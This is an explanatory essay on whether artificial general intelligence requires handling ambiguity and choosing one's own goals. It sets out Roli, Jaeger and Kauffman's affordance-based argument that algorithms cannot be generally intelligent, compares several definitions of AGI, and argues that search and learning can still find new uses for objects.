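# Does general intelligence require handling ambiguity and choosing one's own goals, and can AI do either?

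## What do general intelligence, ambiguity and choosing goals mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability, as opposed to one that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a system on ordinary computers. Part of the disagreement concerns two things people do every day, which are handling situations that can be interpreted in more than one way and choosing their own goals. Some biologists, philosophers and computer scientists hold that general intelligence requires both, and that no computer program can do either. Their critics reply that programs can handle ambiguity, or that a system can be generally intelligent while pursuing goals somebody else gave it. Several key words have two meanings, and people on opposite sides often use different ones.

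*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), which argues that algorithms cannot achieve AGI, describes a person who comes home to a leaking ceiling and has only a drawer of odds and ends to fix it. One repair is to wrap a cork in a rag soaked in wax, stuff it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman call this jury-rigging, which means solving a problem by using objects in ways their makers never intended.

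The situation is ambiguous because the person might deal with water on the floor by using a plug, a bucket or a phone call to the neighbour upstairs, and she can't tell from the room alone which of these counts as dealing with it. She also has to see that a cork could plug a leak in the ceiling, when all her experience of corks involves bottles. And she has to care about something, or no object in the drawer is of any use to her. If she wants a dry floor, she reaches for the cork, but if she only wants to sleep, a towel on the floor to deaden the dripping will do.

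### Ambiguity and ill-defined problems

Information is ambiguous when it can be read in more than one way, either about the facts or about what somebody wants. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) discusses a standard example of ambiguity about the facts, in which councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader needs some knowledge of councils and demonstrations to work out who "they" are. An instruction to "sort out the ceiling" is ambiguous about what the speaker wants, which might be a patch by tonight or a new roof by spring.

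An ill-defined problem is harder because nobody has fixed the goal, the options or the measure of success in advance. Chess is well defined, with a known starting position, a list of legal moves and a clear test for winning. Roitblat contrasts it with climate change, where people cannot even agree whether the problem is to take carbon out of the air or to put less in, and where much of the work is framing the question.

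Roitblat complains that when AI succeeds on an ill-defined problem, a person has usually turned it into a well-defined one first. In a Bongard problem, for example, the solver looks at two sets of six simple drawings and has to name a feature that every drawing in the first set has and none in the second does. In 2018, a developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to handle a version of this. He first trained it on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, and he replaced the open question with a choice between two pictures. Roitblat credits Kharagorgiev with most of the intelligence in the result.

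The sentence about the councillors has a right answer, so researchers can use it in a test and mark the response. An ill-defined problem may have no answer key, and a high score on sentences like the one about the councillors is weak evidence that a system can handle ill-defined problems.

### Two kinds of perspective-taking

"Taking a perspective" can mean seeing a problem in a new way. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Roitblat describes an example that the psychologist Norman Maier studied in 1931. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both at once, and the task is to tie them together. The room also contains a table, a wrench, a screwdriver and a lighter. The solution is to tie the screwdriver to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other string. Until solvers see the screwdriver as a pendulum weight, they have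 little way of telling whether they are getting closer to the solution, so such puzzles are difficult for methods that improve step by step.

The same phrase can also mean grasping what another person knows or wants, which psychologists call theory of mind. In a sample test item from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), Mary picks up a can of Pringles in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the question is whether she knows. She doesn't, and answering correctly requires separating what she knows from what the reader has been told.

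These are separate abilities. Solving the string problem doesn't require understanding another person's mind, and answering the question about Mary doesn't require a new idea about cans. When Roli and colleagues list taking perspectives among the marks of general intelligence, most of their examples involve seeing something in a new way. One is a riddle about rows of digits that has no simple arithmetical solution, and the reader solves it by looking at the digits' shapes and counting the closed loops. A language model that correctly answers the question about Mary is therefore not yet a counterexample to their view. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind but none for what they call adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule only from being told whether each guess is right or wrong.

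### Assigned, inferred and own goals

An assigned goal is one that somebody else states, as when a landlord tells a tenant to stop a leak. An inferred goal is one that a person or system works out from evidence about what counts as success. For example, a guest who sees her host laying towels around the piano concludes, without being told, that the piano must stay dry. An own goal is one that a person or system adopts without either an instruction or such evidence.

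Inferred goals and own goals are easy to confuse from outside because nobody gave an order in either case. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the goal a mistake. The guest can be wrong about the piano because there is a fact about what her host wants, but there is no such fact if she decides to take up the piano herself. An AI system that starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions and discovers that coins raise its score has inferred a goal.

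Goals also divide into final goals, which someone pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which are means to them. The person under the ceiling softens wax to seal the cork, and seals the cork to keep the floor dry. A system can invent hundreds of subgoals while its final goal remains the one in its instructions. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, does not cover subgoals.

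Roli and colleagues say that choosing a goal involves both wanting something in the first place and ranking a particular goal above the alternatives. A delivery robot that recharges before its next round seems to rank its subgoals without wanting anything, so the dispute is about wanting rather than ranking subgoals.

### Algorithms, agents and models

In this debate, an algorithm is any procedure that a universal Turing machine could carry out. This machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. It can imitate any other Turing machine whose table is written on its tape. An ordinary computer can compute anything a universal Turing machine can, up to the limits of memory and time, and nothing more. This definition is broader than the everyday sense of an algorithm as a recipe. It includes the program that steers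 a robot, and it includes a neural network, even though no programmer wrote down the rules the network follows. A proof that algorithms cannot do something would therefore apply to practically every AI system now running.

"Agent" has a broad meaning and a narrower one. AI researchers use it for anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which includes a thermostat. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, notes that the independent pursuit of goals was historically not a criterion. Roli and colleagues use the word in a biological sense, for a living system that starts actions from within itself, for its own ends, and keeps itself in existence by continually making and repairing its own parts. A bacterium qualifies, even without consciousness or a nerve cell, but a thermostat doesn't. When they write that there is "no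 agency at all" in an AI agent, they mean agency in this biological sense, so the fact that AI agents book flights doesn't refute them.

"Autonomy" has a similar split. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, apply it to systems that plan and carry out a series of actions toward specific goals without step-by-step guidance. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) calls this directed autonomy, meaning how much a system can accomplish once someone has instructed it to act on its own. A system can have a great deal of directed autonomy without ever choosing a final goal.

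Most of the AI systems in the dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict pieces of text. Another way of training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it went. The training procedure then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers commonly use both methods, one after the other. On its own, a model only turns one text into another. The harness is the software around it that stores its notes, runs the searches and programs specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back in. If a model with a harness appears to set itself a goal, the goal may come from the training, the instructions or the harness, and finding out which takes some care.

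### Four definitions of general intelligence

The most demanding of the four comes from Roitblat's 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, and Roli and colleagues adopt it. It has seven parts: reasoning and problem-solving; learning; making inferences; using common sense; defining and adjusting one's own goals; dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations; and creating new representations of what one has learned. Roli and colleagues offer little argument for the part about goals, writing that "obviously" a truly general AI would have to find and refine its goals without human help.

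Roitblat's reason is that general intelligence should cover the full range of problems that people solve, and people also find and frame their problems. His 2025 essay lists seventeen things that humans supply to a language model, including the training data, the number of layers and the selection of problems. It lists one thing that the machine supplies, the adjustment of its parameters. The list combines very different kinds of help. People don't choose the number of layers in their own cortex, for example, and we don't consider them less intelligent for that. The selection of problems is the item that bears on goals. Roitblat allows that machines may achieve general intelligence, given inventions that nobody has yet made.

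In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) instead looked for the common core of psychologists' definitions, and defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Building in a goal would limit the agent to that one, and explaining it in words would presuppose language, so they used a reward signal to convey the goal, as in reinforcement learning. Formally, the agent is a function π that takes the history so far, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… (observations, rewards and actions in turn), and returns the next action. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1.

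The environment fixes what earns the reward, so π doesn't include it. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, and an intelligent player will notice if the coins are biased and change policy. The example doesn't consider whether the player has any use for the money. Legg and Hutter also considered an agent that is intelligent but has no objective, and set it aside, arguing that nobody could observe its intelligence.

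In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Each task has its own scoring function. The system writes a program for the task, the program responds to a situation, the scoring function returns a score and feedback, and the system revises itself. Chollet assumes that the system aims for high scores and says explicitly that he does not try to model why it would. He also grants that other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

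The newest of the four, from Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that into ten abilities worth ten points each, following a standard theory of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Choosing goals is not on the list. The nearest entry is planning, worth one point and described as devising a sequence of actions "to achieve a specific goal". The sample item provides the goal, which is to fit three cities and a meeting with a friend into a fourteen-day trip. Another item, listing as many uses of a pencil as possible, touches on jury-rigging.

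Most definitions of general intelligence don't require a system to choose its own goals. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) compares five definitions, four of which concern achieving goals or maximising reward. Only the one from Roli and colleagues requires the system to identify its goals for itself. Few of the others explicitly reject this requirement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) scores prominent definitions on how clearly they state whether autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. Only Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades autonomy on a separate scale, received the top score. Readers have to infer the answer from the definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues. The scores are one person's judgement, but the texts support them for those two definitions.

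The choice of definition therefore decides part of the dispute, regardless of the evidence. A system that could do everything an educated adult can, but took every final goal from its users, would count as AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and not under Roitblat's list. No experiment could settle the matter, because the two sides could agree about everything the system does.

Unlike choosing goals, handling ambiguity has some place in all four definitions. Legg and Hutter require success in environments that nobody could fully anticipate, Chollet requires a system to learn new skills for tasks it did not know in advance, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether it can infer unstated rules. Roitblat asks for more than they do. In the schemes of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, a score always exists, even if the system has to discover it, while the person under the leaking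 ceiling must decide for herself what repair would be good enough. If algorithms could not find a new use for a cork, that would count against AGI on all four definitions, but an inability to want a dry floor would count against it only on Roitblat's.

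## What is the argument that an algorithm cannot have general intelligence?

Finding a new use for a cork and wanting a dry floor look like separate abilities. Roli and colleagues argue that finding the use depends on the wanting, because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to see a plug in a cork. Algorithms, they say, want nothing. Roli is a computer scientist, Jaeger works on complex systems and Kauffman is a theoretical biologist. Their paper came out in January 2022, when the newest language model they could discuss was GPT-3. In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

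1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances, meaning the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a particular agent.
2. Affordances depend on the agent's goals and on the actions it can take, and goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another.
3. Nobody can therefore list all the uses of an object in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
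4. An algorithm works only within its ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that its program can represent, together with whatever follows from them.
5. An algorithm therefore cannot find an affordance that its ontology does not already contain or imply.
6. Therefore no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues hold that organisms, down to bacteria, do find new affordances. They conclude that organisms are not Turing machines.

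### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" in the 1960s for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A staircase is a way up for someone who can climb it but an obstacle for someone who uses a wheelchair, so the affordance depends on the person as well as the staircase. Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a logic of affordances*, treat it as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, describe it more briefly as "the use of X to accomplish Y", where Y can be an action or a biological function.

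Goals, actions and affordances also change one another. Suppose the person under the leaking ceiling climbs onto a table to reach the hole and notices water running toward the lamp. Now she wants to cut the power before she plugs the hole, so the fuse box in the hall, irrelevant a minute ago, matters more than the cork. If she learns to seal a hole with wax, she may later buy a leaking boat she would not have considered before, and try to seal it the same way. Roli and colleagues say this process never ends, because each step creates options that did not exist before. They use Kauffman's term "adjacent possible" for the options one step away from the present situation.

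The first premise is that general intelligence needs this ability. Roli and colleagues argue for it by connecting affordances to what they think general intelligence consists of, including shifting perspective and handling ambiguity. Their example is the riddle about rows of digits. Eisele's *Pre-School Math Problem* gives a common version, in which the reader sees twenty rows such as 8809 = 6, 7111 = 0 and 0000 = 4, and has to complete 2581 = ?. The number on the right is the number of closed loops in the digits on the left. A 0, 6 or 9 has one loop, an 8 has two, and a 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 has none, so the answer is 2.

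Each digit in the riddle is ambiguous because it is both a sign for a quantity and a shape on paper. A solver could ignore the shapes, treat every digit as an unknown, work out from 0000 = 4 that a zero is worth 1, and continue until 2581 comes out as 2. But this produces only a table of values, with no reason for any of them. No row in Eisele's version contains a 4, so the table has no value for it, while a solver who has noticed that each value is the number of loops in the digit's shape can count the loops in a 4.

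### Why nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver

People use screwdrivers to tighten screws, open cans of paint, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Kauffman and Roli add that somebody could tie one to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent the spear out for 5% of the catch. They argue that there is no definite number of uses, though they don't claim the number is infinite, because nobody could know that. The uses depend on what else exists and on what people want, and both keep changing. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electric connection, and we don't know what people will do with one in the next thousand years.

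They call the number of uses "indefinite". Kauffman explains in a recent interview, *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, that this means nobody can list the uses, put them in order or deduce one from another.

The lack of order matters because a computer can easily list some infinite collections. Each whole number has a successor, so a program can start at 1, keep adding 1, and eventually reach any number you name. But the uses of a screwdriver are only labels, like the names of colours, and "wedging a door" has no successor. Roli and Kauffman (2020) argue in *Emergence of Organisms* that no algorithm can list these uses, even implicitly by returning the "next use" on request.

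Roli and colleagues use an engine block, the heavy metal casting that holds a car's cylinders, to explain why nobody can deduce one use of an object from another. Manufacturers make the block to drive a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a rack for wine bottles (which fit in the cylinder bores), a large paperweight, or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who uses it as a paperweight needs it to be heavy and stay put, and can ignore the shape of its corners, which matters for cracking coconuts. Each use depends on only some of the block's properties, so a description that fully explains one use may omit everything another use needs.

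The same goes for dividing an object into parts. Most people will say a car is for transport and divide it into an engine, wheels and so on, according to what each contributes to moving. Roli and colleagues imagine somebody who thinks a car is for frying eggs. For that person, the main part is the hot surface of the engine block, and the wheels hardly matter. They conclude that no single way of dividing a car into parts is the correct one, because the division depends on the use.

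### What a program can reach

Someone has to decide how to represent an engine block before a program can do anything with it. For a planning program, for example, programmers specify a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, including what must be true before each action can happen and what becomes true afterwards. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

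Such a program can discover that an engine block will open a coconut if it has a list of the block's properties that includes rigid, sharp corners; a rule that breakable things break when they hit rigid, sharp corners; and the fact that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues accept this, but reply that the use was then already implicit in what the programmers wrote. If the program has only the information that the block is heavy and that heavy things hold paper down, it will discover that the block can serve as a paperweight but never that it can open a coconut.

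Roli and colleagues extend the point to all algorithms by arguing that computation is a form of deduction, a claim for which they cite the logician Saul Kripke. A computer running a neural network applies fixed rules of arithmetic to numbers, so its output follows from the program and the input much as a theorem follows from axioms. Roli and colleagues do allow that algorithms produce one kind of novelty, new combinations of existing elements, and that the number of combinations may be enormous.

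Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm to a builder who has only LEGO bricks. The bricks have known shapes and fit together in known ways. With enough of them the builder can make endlessly many things, but all are combinations of known pieces. The paper compares people to a builder who also has sticky tape and a cutter. The tape can join bricks that don't fit together, and the cutter can turn a brick into pieces of any shape. Nobody can then list all the components or the rules for joining them, and whether a joint makes sense depends on the builder's circumstances and whims.

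### Induction, deduction and abduction

Roli and colleagues argue that all three standard forms of reasoning, including generalising from examples and guessing at explanations, work with categories the reasoner already has. On their account, a program could not find the missing use by any of them.

Induction goes from particular cases to a general claim, as when someone who has seen many black ravens concludes that all ravens are black. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but to reach it the observer already needed the categories "raven" and "black". Deduction goes from the general to the particular, and the same limit is easier to see there. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, and every term in that conclusion was in the premises.

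Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation. When a car won't start, for example, the driver supposes that the battery is dead. But the driver has already decided that the car is for transport and has divided it into parts, including a battery. Somebody who wanted to use the car to fry eggs would need to divide it differently and would diagnose different faults. Roli and colleagues argue that abduction chooses among the causes that a division provides and does not produce a new division.

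They say the same about reasoning with probabilities. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and adjusts it as evidence comes in. A program could use this method to keep improving engine blocks as paperweights, but it would never learn that they can be used to crack coconuts, because it has no hypothesis about that use.

Roli and colleagues say that organisms get new categories in another way, through semiosis, or the making of meaning. Something in the surroundings comes to matter to the organism in a way it had not before. They cite crows that solve problems in several steps with improvised tools, and chimpanzees that learn to use tools. They also cite the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around a dark room, bumping into furniture, until he found the light switch and moved on to the next dark room.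 Roli and colleagues call each of these moves an insight, and they say that it is neither deduction nor induction and that no algorithm performs it.

### Why an algorithm cannot want anything

Roli and colleagues attribute all this to one cause, that algorithms cannot want anything. Having a goal involves wanting something, and they argue that wanting requires needs. An organism has needs because it must keep making and repairing its own parts (autopoiesis) to survive, so food is good for a bacterium and poison is bad. A program doesn't maintain itself this way, so in their view nothing is good or bad for it.

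They also say that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, even if in complex and probabilistic ways, whereas an organism's behaviour comes partly from its own organisation, which its earlier activity has shaped. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) later put self-manufacture first among three fundamental differences between living systems and algorithms, because it lets living systems set their own goals.

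Roli and Kauffman say that a robot's goals come from its designers. In their example, designers give a robot that sweeps a floor and recharges itself a camera, proximity sensors, a battery gauge, wheels and a vacuum cleaner. They are unlikely to add a thermometer or a laser pointer, because they have already imagined how the robot will do the job. They also write the evaluation function, the formula that scores its behaviour. The robot can then learn to do what its designers want, using the features of the world that they thought relevant.

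Wanting matters for finding uses because a goal determines which of an object's properties are relevant. An engine block has corners, but it also has a colour, a temperature, a serial number and a smell of oil. The corners stand out to a hungry person who wants to crack open a coconut. Roli and colleagues write that, to an algorithm, "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time".

### The robot and the coconut

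An engineer might answer that we can give the machine a goal, put it in a body and let it explore. The real world isn't limited to what a programmer has described, so a robot could encounter properties of objects that nobody told it about. Roli and colleagues accept that robots learn from experience. For instance, a four-legged robot can learn a fast and steady gait from the forces it senses in its legs. That robot has a score to improve, such as forward speed, and a slightly better gait earns a slightly better score.

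They then imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts. Throwing them at the wall doesn't work, and the only available tool is an engine block, which the robot currently uses as a paperweight. The robot moves at random. One move brings it into contact with the block, and its sensors register something hard and sharp. Another move pushes the block to the left. Only the first result will turn out to be useful, but nothing in the robot's program distinguishes it from the second. Even if tipping the block over happened to crack a coconut beside it, the robot would still have to connect that accident with the properties that caused it.

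The problem is harder when the solution takes several steps, as the repair with cork, rag, wax and tape does. A half-finished repair may be no better than none, so the robot has no rising score to guide it. Roli and colleagues add that every step opens possibilities nobody could have specified beforehand, so there is no fixed set of options to search. They conclude that reaching the goal would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". The designers could program in the fact that hard corners open coconuts, but then the robot would not have discovered anything.

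### Four objections and the replies

Roli and colleagues anticipate four objections. One is that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, finds correlations in large data sets that nobody suspected. If a network can represent a correlation that no programmer put in, it seems to have added to its own ontology. They reply that the ontology is still there, though nobody wrote it down, because the algorithm and the training set-up determine which variables the network can relate. The designers also choose the evaluation function, even when it is "task-agnostic", meaning that it rewards something general such as coordinated movement. Without any such choices, all regularities in the data would count equally, and the network would have no basis for selecting meaningful ones over pure coincidences.

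Another objection is that machines can surprise us, as when chess programs make moves that their own programmers could not have predicted. Roli and colleagues attribute this surprise to human limits. The program's move follows from its rules and the position on the board, and a person with enough time and patience could work it out. The only way to learn the output of some programs is to run them in full, but Roli and colleagues point out that these programs are still algorithms.

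Roli and colleagues have more sympathy with people who say that computing may change, perhaps because AI systems will take over the design of AI. They too believe that the future is open and will surprise us. Their claim is about AI based on Turing machines, and they say they are open to suggestions for getting beyond it. An AI that designed better algorithms would still be designing algorithms, so the argument would still apply unless the AI also changed the kind of machine.

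The objection they call "quite serious" is that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency, which would leave the argument with no practical importance. They concede that people are easily fooled. At the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, a dot of red light on the wall used to slip away whenever visitors tried to touch it. It seemed to tease them, but a simple feedback mechanism controlled it.

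They then ask whether they have made the same mistake about bacteria and crows, and give two reasons for thinking not. Their account of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, which the dot of light does not do. It also lets scientists ask questions that would not come up if they treated an organism only as a device that turns inputs into outputs. They admit that nobody has tested these basic abilities in a laboratory, though they expect somebody will. Both reasons concern which theory explains more, and neither gives an observer a way to tell from behaviour alone whether a machine is an agent or an imitation.

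### How far the conclusion goes

Roli and colleagues deny that AGI can be "fully attained" in a system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, with or without a robot body, but they write that "powerful AI systems" with "quite impressive and general abilities" may still be possible. They also accept that computer simulations may reproduce some, or even most, of what an organism does, and that scientists can extend a model to include a behaviour it leaves out. In their view this work never ends, because every model will miss some behaviour. They compare this with a mathematical result on living systems by the biologist Robert Rosen.

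They leave room for machines that are not algorithmic. The obvious candidate, they say, is biological robotics, which builds computing devices or robots out of living cells. They are both curious and apprehensive about this. They argue that an AGI that really chose its own goals would by definition not share ours, and that people might be unable to control it, which would defeat the purpose of building helpful technology. In their view, algorithmic machines pose no such threat because they will not want to replace us. They still call for rules on AI because a system can do harm without wanting anything.

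The argument's second conclusion is that no algorithm will reproduce the open-endedness of biological evolution. In Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some have become parasites on others. Roli and colleagues say that these digital organisms can live on a "new" source of food only because the designers defined it as possible food when they set up the simulation. They argue that biological evolution has no such limit.

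In the interview, Kauffman sees "vast promise" in AI for monitoring ecosystems and for balancing many goals that people have stated in advance. But he says it cannot invent or predict the new variables that evolution and the economy will make relevant.

### From swim bladders to computers

Kauffman developed much of this argument to explain evolution, well before he applied it to AI. In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) used "agent" in a biological sense, giving the example of a bacterium that swims toward sugar. In *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) argued that nobody could list in advance all the "preadaptations", which are features of an organism that turn out to be useful for something new. He illustrated this with a comic story about a squirrel with flaps of skin between her wrists and ankles, who jumps out of a tree to escape an owl and discovers that she can fly.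 He concluded that nobody knows in advance which variables a theory of future life would need. He did expect people to build agents in this biological sense within about twenty years, through work somewhere between biology and nanotechnology.

The adjacent possible began as an idea about chemistry. Kauffman's definition, quoted in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), covers molecules that don't yet exist but are "one reaction step away from the actual". He extended it to living things, where every new feature can make further ones possible. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) gives the example of the swim bladder, the air sac that lets a fish float at a steady depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. Once swim bladders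 existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them, a habitat that no earlier list would have included.

Longo and colleagues wrote that no algorithm can list the possible uses of an organism's parts. Two years later, in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, Kauffman (2014) made the stronger claim that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, "nor, in general, find a new use". He identified this with the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter in a situation without checking them all. The argument about AGI relies on the stronger claim, because a machine that could find new uses one at a time would not need a complete list.

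Roli and Kauffman applied the argument to robots in 2020, when they were more hopeful about artificial systems. They wrote that a robot cannot identify affordances unless it can develop its own sensors and means of acting, and they discussed how designers might make that possible. The 2022 paper argues that even robots that can alter their own bodies cannot have general intelligence as long as an algorithm controls them.

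Kauffman and Roli gave the argument a mathematical form in *The World Is Not a Theorem*. In set theory, two sets are the same if and only if they have the same members. They argue that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver or an engine block, so nobody can check whether the two lists match. They infer that the uses of an object do not form a set, and that no mathematics based on sets can predict new uses. In *A third transition in science?* (2023), they repeat this reasoning and say that it rules out general AI, but they call it "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration". They doubt that a formal proof is possible, because it would probably have to use set theory to show that set theory does not apply.

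## If an object's uses cannot be listed, can an algorithm still find new ones?

Nobody can list every possible use for a screwdriver. Roli and colleagues conclude from this that no algorithm can find a use its programmers did not supply or imply. But people find lost keys without listing every place the keys could be, so the lack of a complete list does not by itself rule out AGI. The argument also needs a reason why a program could never find the particular use that a situation calls for.

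### Listing and finding

Arithmetic shows that algorithms can find new members of a set even when no algorithm can list the whole set. Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that no program can list all the true statements about whole numbers without also listing some false ones. Yet programs prove new statements about whole numbers all the time, and for any truth that one program misses, some other program with stronger axioms can prove it. Roli and colleagues compare their result with Gödel's, and they note that number theory stayed usable after his proof because the statements it can't prove rarely come up. If the comparison holds, we should expect any given algorithm to miss some uses of an engine block, but that doesn't mean it can never find a new one.

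A program can list an object's uses if they can be put into words. Roli and Kauffman argued in 2020 that the uses of a screwdriver have no order, so a program cannot step from one to the next. But a program can put descriptions of those uses in alphabetical order and step through them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible strings of 20 words. One of them is "hit the coconut against a sharp corner of the engine block until the shell cracks and then drink the milk". A program that prints the strings one after another will eventually print that one, along with every other use that can be described in 20 of those words, including uses that nobody will think of for a thousand years.

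This doesn't contradict what Roli and Kauffman say about lists, since nearly everything the program prints is nonsense and it has no way of printing the uses alone. The program is also useless in practice. At a billion strings a second it would need 10⁷¹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Somebody would then have to pick the good suggestions out of the gibberish. The difficulties are therefore search and recognition. Both are serious, but the uses are not out of reach in principle, so a better method can shorten the search.

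A defender might object that future uses will need words nobody has yet, just as there was no word for an electric connection in 1265. The program could print strings of letters instead of words, but a reader in 1265 would not have understood "short the electric connection", let alone known that anyone would want to do it. The objection is right that recognizing a use depends on what exists at the time and what people know about it, but this limits people as much as machines. Nobody alive in 1265 could have found that use either, so a machine's failure to name the screwdriver's uses in the year 3000 does not distinguish it from us.

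*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) reviews mathematical models of collections that grow in ways nobody has listed. In one model, coloured balls are repeatedly drawn from an urn. Whenever a colour comes up for the first time, balls in new colours are added, so that each novelty makes others possible, as in Kauffman's adjacent possible. The model predicts how quickly novelties should appear, and Loreto and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia edits, online tags, the words in texts and people's listening habits. In a collection of books, for example, the number of different words grows roughly as the length of the text to the power 0.45, so ten times as much text has about three times as many different words. Because the colours are only labels, the model doesn't predict what the next novelty will be, so it doesn't refute the claim that nobody can predict new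 uses. But neither a person nor a machine has to predict a use in order to find it.

### The coconut robot again

We can estimate how long the coconut robot would need to open the coconut by blind trial and error. Suppose the robot has 20 actions, such as grasping, lifting, turning and letting go, and that some sequence of four of them brings the coconut down on a corner of the engine block. There are 20⁴, or 160,000, such sequences to try. At ten seconds a trial, with someone putting everything back in place each time, the robot will get through all of them in less than 19 days. It needs only a way to check after each trial whether the coconut is open, not insight or a score that rises as it gets closer.

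Roli and colleagues say that such a search has no fixed set of options, because each step opens new ones. But the robot is searching its own movements, which its motors determine, rather than the possibilities of the world. Tipping the block over may have effects no engineer foresaw, but the robot still has the same twenty actions.

But trying every sequence soon becomes hopeless. With ten steps instead of four, there are about 10 trillion sequences, and the robot would need over three million years. A model of physics, meaning some way of predicting roughly what a movement will do, would let the robot discard sequences in which the coconut never hits anything hard. If that leaves five plausible actions at each step instead of 20, there are 625 four-step sequences, and the trials take under two hours. Roli and colleagues would reply that the use was then implicit in the model. Perhaps it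 was, but in the same way that it is implicit in what a child learns from dropping cups. The model could include how hard things break brittle ones without containing anything about engine blocks, and the robot could learn it from its own trials.

Roli and colleagues also ask how the robot could know that "hard and sharp" will matter while "move to the left" won't. It can find out only after a coconut opens, by repeating the successful sequence with one change at a time and seeing which changes stop a coconut from opening. For example, it could bring the coconut down on the flat side of the block, then on a corner, then on a corner further to the left.

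The example assumes that somebody chose 20 sensible actions. If the robot had to search through tiny movements of each motor, the numbers would be far larger, and a good choice of actions or a good model would matter more. The calculation shows that a search can find the use, but how long a real robot would take depends on how well it narrows that search.

Roli and Kauffman themselves described a robot that benefits from an accidental dent. It has an aluminium body and sweeps a floor with bumps near the recharging sockets. One day it hits something rigid, and the resulting dent happens to fit the bumps, so the robot can reach the sockets faster. They used the story to show how affordances arise from accidents. If the robot also learned from its battery gauge which routes save charge, it could start to use the dent deliberately, although its designers never thought of dents.

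### Do algorithms only deduce?

Roli and colleagues give another reason for thinking that a program cannot get beyond its ontology: "All algorithms operate deductively." This is right in one sense. A computer that runs the same program on the same input, including any random numbers, always produces the same output, and a person could derive that output by hand. But the derivation starts from both the program and the input, and the designers write only the program.

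A program that maps the seabed from sonar echoes applies the same few formulas to every echo, but it can draw a mountain that nobody knew was there. The mountain follows deductively from the formulas and the echoes, and the echoes contain information that the people who wrote the formulas didn't have. Training data can likewise bring in information that a language model's developers don't have, because none of them has read all of the text.

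They replied to the example of deep learning that a network can only relate variables that its designers defined. On this view, the sonar program discovered a new mountain but no new kind of thing, because it already had a variable for depth. How much this limits a network depends on the variables. In a network that takes in photographs, the variables are the brightness values of the pixels, and none of them stands for a corner or a coconut. A camera with a million pixels can record any scene in front of it, including tools that nobody has invented yet. Training can produce a part of the network that responds to corners, even though no designer defined a variable for them.

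The comparison with LEGO has the same weakness. A builder can't find new uses if each brick is a whole object with one approved use. But if the bricks are pixels, letters or small motor movements, they can be combined into things the designers had no concept of. A robot with no thermometer may well overlook a use that depends on heat, just as people may overlook uses that depend on radio waves until they build an instrument to detect them.

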